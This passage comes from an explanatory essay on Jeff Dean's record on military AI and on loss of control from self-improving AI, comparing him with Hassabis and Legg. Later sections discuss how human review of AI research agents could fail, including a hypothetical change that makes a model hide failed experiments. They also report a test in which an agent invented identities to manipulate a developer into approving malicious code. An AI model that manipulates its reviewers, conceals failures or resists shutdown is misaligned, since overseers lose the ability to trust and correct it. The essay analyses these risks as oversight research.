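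Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use". Dean wrote on X that mass surveillance violates the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches, and "has a chilling effect on freedom of expression". In February 2026, more than 100 of Google's AI staff then sent him a letter asking him to press for the same limits at Google as Anthropic's, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*.

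The government cancelled Anthropic's contracts and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation it had previously applied only to foreign firms. Anthropic sued on 9 March. Within hours, Dean and 36 other employees of Google and OpenAI filed an amicus brief, a filing by outsiders who want to persuade the court. They signed in a personal capacity (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). According to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic*, they argued that Anthropic's limits were justified and that the government's punishment was an arbitrary use of power that would damage the industry.

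The brief commits Dean to less than the pledge does. Its signatories wrote that the best current systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting", according to Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* (2026). Someone could accept that and still support autonomous weapons once they become reliable. The pledge says people should never delegate the decision to kill to a machine. On surveillance, the brief opposes mass monitoring of Americans, whereas Google's original ban was not limited to Americans.

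Signing the brief still had a downside. Google owned a stake in Anthropic, so the brief was not entirely against its financial interests, but Google was also negotiating its own contract with the Pentagon. Turner quotes a New York Times report that the signatures made some officials more worried that Google might back out of military work again.

On 27 April, Google signed an agreement that lets the Pentagon use its AI in classified work for "any lawful government purpose". That same day, more than 560 employees urged Pichai to refuse classified work. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reported that a Pentagon official and Google had confirmed the agreement. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) noted that the military's classified networks handle work including mission planning and weapons targeting.

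According to press reports that Turner quotes, Google and the Pentagon agreed that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to veto lawful operations, and must help adjust its safety filters if the government asks. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) quotes a statement in which Google defended the agreement as support for national security alongside other leading AI companies.

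Turner had tried to get Dean to prevent this. He organised the staff letter, recruited Dean for the brief and met him for lunch on 17 March. He proposed that Dean head a seven-member board to review military contracts, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner believes that Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave. He infers from the lack of binding limits in the final terms that Dean made no such threat.

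That inference is weak because Dean may have objected in private and lost. Turner acknowledges that readers cannot check his account of private conversations. Hassabis, too, had once fought Pichai for a more independent DeepMind and failed. Turner credits Dean as the only Google executive who acted publicly.

Dean stayed for just over three months after the deal, co-leading the model that Google was supplying. Whether this broke his pledge depends on what "support" means. If it means working on a weapon or knowingly supplying one, nothing public shows that he did. If it includes improving a general model for a military that wants autonomous weapons and has accepted no binding limit, he did support such weapons during those months. Turner prefers the broader reading. After Dean left, Turner added a note to *Why I left Google DeepMind* saying that Dean had now honoured the pledge, while admitting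 that no public information linked his departure to the deal.

### Did Dean meet his own standard?

The Gebru dispute should count most in judging Dean's record, because he had the most authority in it. His method depends on people who look for harms and are free to report them. Gebru's team did that work, and Google tried to withdraw their paper for faults that a revision could have fixed. Dean defended the decision, and he has a fair point about one of the figures. He would have better met his own standard by publishing the correction next to her paper.

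His energy research is the best evidence in his favour. He and his colleagues explained their calculations and released figures that others could use, which is more than most AI companies had done. Openness about energy use also suited Google, since the results made its data centres look good. He and his colleagues left out totals that might have looked worse, such as Gemini's overall electricity use.

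Pichai made the final decision on weapons and surveillance, so Google's contract is poor evidence of what Dean wanted. While Google was still negotiating, Dean publicly took a position that was awkward for the company. He did not publicly explain how he could keep the pledge and continue leading Gemini after Google signed. A short explanation would have been a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and his colleagues would have learned what he thought the pledge required.

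## Loss of control and self-improving AI: Dean compared with Hassabis and Legg

Dean gave his fullest public answer on loss of control in February 2025, while he was still Google's chief scientist. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him and Noam Shazeer, another co-lead of Gemini, and pressed them on what would happen if AI began to build better AI.

### The interview with Patel

Patel asked them to compare two futures. In one, AI improves slowly over two decades and developers correct their mistakes as they go. In the other, AI systems help build their successors and go from being fairly good AI researchers to superhuman ones within two years. Shazeer leaned towards the second future and joked that he had stopped cleaning his garage because he was waiting for the robots.

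Dean did not choose between them. He said models were improving a great deal with each generation and he did not expect this to slow down soon. A model that could split a simple task into 10 parts and succeed 80% of the time might be followed, in two or three generations, by one that could split a hard task into 100 or 1,000 parts and succeed 90% of the time. He named two dangers, misinformation and automated hacking, and recommended Google's AI Principles as a way to think about them.

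Patel replied that a company can fix mistakes of that kind by retraining the model. He worried about a model that helps to write its successor while pursuing an aim its developers did not intend. That model might pass the aim on to its successor, and the developers might notice only when they faced millions of copies of an AI that could program as well as Dean.

In response, Dean rejected both the extreme view that AI will become so much better than people at everything that it overwhelms them and the opposite extreme that nobody needs to worry. He placed himself "somewhere in the middle" and cited the Shaping AI paper. He argued that both extremes treat the path of AI as something that people merely watch. He wanted to steer it towards uses such as education and healthcare, and away from a future in which computers "take over and have unlimited control". He thought policy and technical safeguards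 might help with that. He called it "an engineering problem" and compared it to writing software for aircraft, which has a good safety record despite the risks of flying.

Dean described AI takeover as an outcome that people should work to prevent, so it would be wrong to cite him as dismissing it. But he gave no probability and did not mention extinction. Someone who sees a 1% chance of catastrophe and someone who sees a 30% chance could both fall between the two extremes he described.

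Patel also asked what Dean would want to know before he let Gemini write the code for its own successor, given that AI would soon write much of the checking software too. Dean named no particular test, but said the system could explore research ideas while a person decided which of its changes went into the main code. He also wanted developers to understand what their systems can do and not release harmful ones. Another safeguard was to offer a model only through an interface the company controls, so the company can see how people use it and set limits. Dean called this "not an easy problem by any means", but thought it was possible to make such systems safe.

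### How far the comparison with aircraft goes

Patel objected that nobody puts a Boeing 737 in a box with a lot of computers and gets version 1,000 back two years later. Shazeer, not Dean, replied that analysing text seems easier than producing it, so language models could detect dangerous output from other models. That may work for many faults, but Patel's point about the checking software applies here too. If the model and its checker come from the same flawed process, they may miss the same things.

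The comparison with aircraft has another weakness. Aircraft engineers test software against a written list of what it must do, but nobody can write a complete list for a large neural network, because its behaviour comes from training. Dean described part of the difficulty earlier in the interview, when he said that neural networks tolerate errors so well that they can work around many kinds of setup mistakes. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence of sound design in a neural network than in a flight computer.

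Aviation safety also depends on outside regulators. In 2018 and 2019, two crashes of the Boeing 737 Max killed 346 people after its software, relying on one faulty sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The American regulator had left much of the checking to Boeing. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft. If AI safety is like aircraft safety, it needs an outside body with the power to take a system out of use, and Dean did not propose one.

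### Limits on the speed of self-improvement

In autumn 2026, about three months after founding Discovery Loop, Dean discussed recursive self-improvement with Fei-Fei Li at a Stanford conference called Confronting Our AI Future. Li complained that Silicon Valley uses the term too loosely, according to 新浪科技. Dean gave the example of an AI system that tries out many designs for a program that reads MRI scans. He would not call this recursive, because the program gets better but the system that proposes the designs does not. He would use the term only if the system became better at research and then used that improvement to propose better experiments.

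Discovery Loop's agents improve the company's own models, but Dean has not said whether those models then propose the next experiments, so it is unclear whether the work is recursive by this standard.

He told Li that automation would speed up research. If an experiment ends at two in the morning, a researcher may not look at it until eight, whereas an automated system can start the next one immediately. But the speedup is limited, because the computers still need time to run each experiment.

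Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose the experiment takes six hours and the researcher takes another six to get back to it. Automation can remove the wait and double the speed of research, but any further gain requires a shorter experiment. In general, if waiting and human work take up a share *p* of each cycle, removing all of it speeds up the cycle by a factor of 1/(1−*p*), which is 2 when *p* is a half and 10 when it is nine-tenths.

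Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and 凤凰网's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) applies it to whole generations of AI. Large training runs last months, and new chips and power supplies take years. The article cites a calculation by the research group Epoch AI that these delays would hold back progress even if algorithm design became 1,000 times faster. It also cites work by the economist Charles Jones and others, who found that keeping chips improving at a steady rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as before.

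The best measurement so far comes from METR, which evaluates AI systems. In November 2026, it estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI's help with research was probably an important reason, although AI could not yet do major work on its own in the key stages of training.

All this is good evidence against endless acceleration, but Patel's worry doesn't depend on acceleration being endless. People can lose control if AI systems change faster than people can understand and correct them, and a tenfold or even twofold speed-up might be enough. In Dean's own example, the time is saved by not waiting for a person to look at the results.

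Automation may also speed up some kinds of research much more than others. Agents learn fastest when their success can be scored quickly and objectively, as it can in work on a model's speed or accuracy. It is much harder to score whether a model would deceive its operators or resist being switched off. Research on what AI can do could therefore advance faster than research on keeping it safe, even if chips and electricity limit both.

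Slow training gives people time to test one generation before it helps build the next, if companies use that time. On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed that Congress require them to do so. Under his proposal, a company could not use a breakthrough model to develop a successor until 60 to 90 days after training it. Some delay is unavoidable, as Dean argues, and Amodei's rule would reserve part of it for safety.

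Others think the danger is close. In September, prominent AI researchers and executives warned that the "window for action may close" once AI starts improving itself (Olson, 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*). A physics professor quoted in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) called fully autonomous self-improvement "the worst idea in the history of humanity". Dean had told Patel that he, too, did not want a system to "go full-on self-improving" with nobody monitoring it. He disagrees with such critics mainly about whether such monitoring would work.

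### Human approval at Discovery Loop's scale

In 2025, Dean said that people would decide which changes to adopt. In his December 2026 post, he wrote that Discovery Loop's software lets the company "automatically improve our systems based on the resulting observations". A person might still approve each change before it takes effect. Companies rarely explain their safety procedures in a funding announcement, so Dean's silence about them is only weak evidence that Discovery Loop has none.

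There are still few enough loops for people to review. The company completed more than 5,000 in about 17 weeks, or roughly 60 each working day. With 43 staff, that is between one and two per person per day, though each loop may contain many experiments. Dean told the Stanford audience that he hopes to make experts 20 to 50 times as productive. If the number of loops per person rose by the same factor, each employee would have between 7 and 17 minutes to review each one, even if they did no other work.

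Review can fail even when there are few changes to check. Suppose an agent proposes a change to the training method that raises a model's test score by 2% but also makes the model less likely to report failed experiments. The reviewer sees tidy code and a better score, and approves it. Changes that are harmless separately can also cause harm when combined. Dean told Patel that improvements that look independent may interact in unexpected ways, and Shazeer said that combining them goes wrong about half the time. They were talking about performance, which their teams measure constantly, and an interaction that made a model less honest would be easier to miss.

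Dean raised a related problem with Li. AI can now produce mathematical proofs that run to hundreds of pages of computer code, and people may find no clear idea in them. Mathematicians can accept such a proof because another program checks every step, but no program can certify that a new training method is safe. A reviewer who does not understand the method therefore has much less to rely on.

An agent could also try to influence the reviewer. In a test that the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed in August 2026, an Anthropic agent invented identities and tried to manipulate a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Dean had recommended this kind of review as a safeguard. The test was unusually permissive, and no known harm followed.

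Google DeepMind's figures offer some reassurance. 凤凰网 reported that AI wrote 91.3% of the company's code changes as of September 2026, but only 11.9% of the requests to add code to the main program were fully autonomous. The company counted a request as autonomous if people had given the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions. People therefore still direct most of the work, but the figure is little evidence of how carefully they read the result. The company's AI agents also control some of the computing power used to develop future Gemini models, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026).

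Dean's other safeguard, a controlled interface, works best against misuse by customers. For example, a company can block someone who asks its model to break into a bank. This safeguard offers less protection from an agent that does AI research inside the company, because the agent needs access to the code and computers behind the interface.

Human approval is still worth keeping because it lets people stop a bad change, and a record of approved changes makes it easier to undo one later. But to answer Patel, Dean would need to add tests that the research agents cannot influence and say which results would make his company stop.

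### Dean, Hassabis and Legg

Hassabis, now chairman of Google DeepMind, and Legg, its chief AGI scientist, have said much more than Dean about the dangers of AGI. In September 2026, they and Manyika launched the DeepMind Institute, which studies how AGI might affect society and what should follow its arrival. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) describes the institute's first essays.

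In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis and Legg signed it, but Dean was not among the prominent signatories. Google's position probably does not explain this, since Manyika also signed and Dean had signed the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons. The missing signature does not show that Dean disagreed with the statement, since he may have disliked the wording or not been asked to sign.

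Dean's place "in the middle" also does not set him apart from people who did sign. According to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, Hassabis told the Wall Street Journal in October 2026 that the public should stop dwelling on a choice between AI destroying the world and creating a utopia. That is close to what Dean told Patel. Hassabis has also said the risk of catastrophe is more than zero, without giving a figure. Legg guessed in 2011 that the chance of extinction soon after human-level AI was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. Dean has given no comparable number.

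Hassabis shortened his forecast during 2026. At Davos in January he gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by the end of the decade, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026). By October he expected AGI in two to three years. His bar for AGI is high, since a system that knew only the science of 1901 would have to work out Einstein's discoveries of 1905. Legg still gives a 50% chance of what he calls minimal AGI by 2028. He rejected claims by OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive that AGI had already arrived, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026).

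Dean has preferred to predict particular abilities. In Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*, an on-stage interview from May 2025, he said that an AI system working round the clock at the level of a junior engineer was probably about a year away. He seems to have been roughly right, judging by Google DeepMind's code figures. Shazeer told Patel that the world economy would almost certainly grow about a hundredfold, but Dean was more cautious and said he was not sure he agreed completely.

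Dean differs most from Hassabis and Legg over competition. Hassabis fears a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). Legg told the Financial Times in September that capabilities must not get ahead of safety. The safeguards Dean described in the Patel interview are ones that a single careful company can adopt, and he did not discuss what it should do if a less careful rival skips them. Shazeer argued that safety is good business because it limits what a company can release. That gives companies less reason to be careful with research models they never release. Dean now has his own stake in the race through Discovery Loop, which Axios lists among the companies organising around self-improving AI.

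None of the three has proposed a complete remedy. In spring 2026, Hassabis called for "smart regulation" that could keep up with the technology. In October he said that regulating something people do not yet understand would almost certainly produce bad rules, which do more harm than no rules. The two views are compatible if he wants flexible rules and dislikes the current bills, but they give a legislator little to act on. Legg said that slowing the release of the most advanced models, as Amodei had suggested, was worth considering if companies could agree on how to do it. This goes further than anything Dean has proposed, but Dean is more specific about what happens inside a company, where a person would decide which of an AI system's changes to keep.
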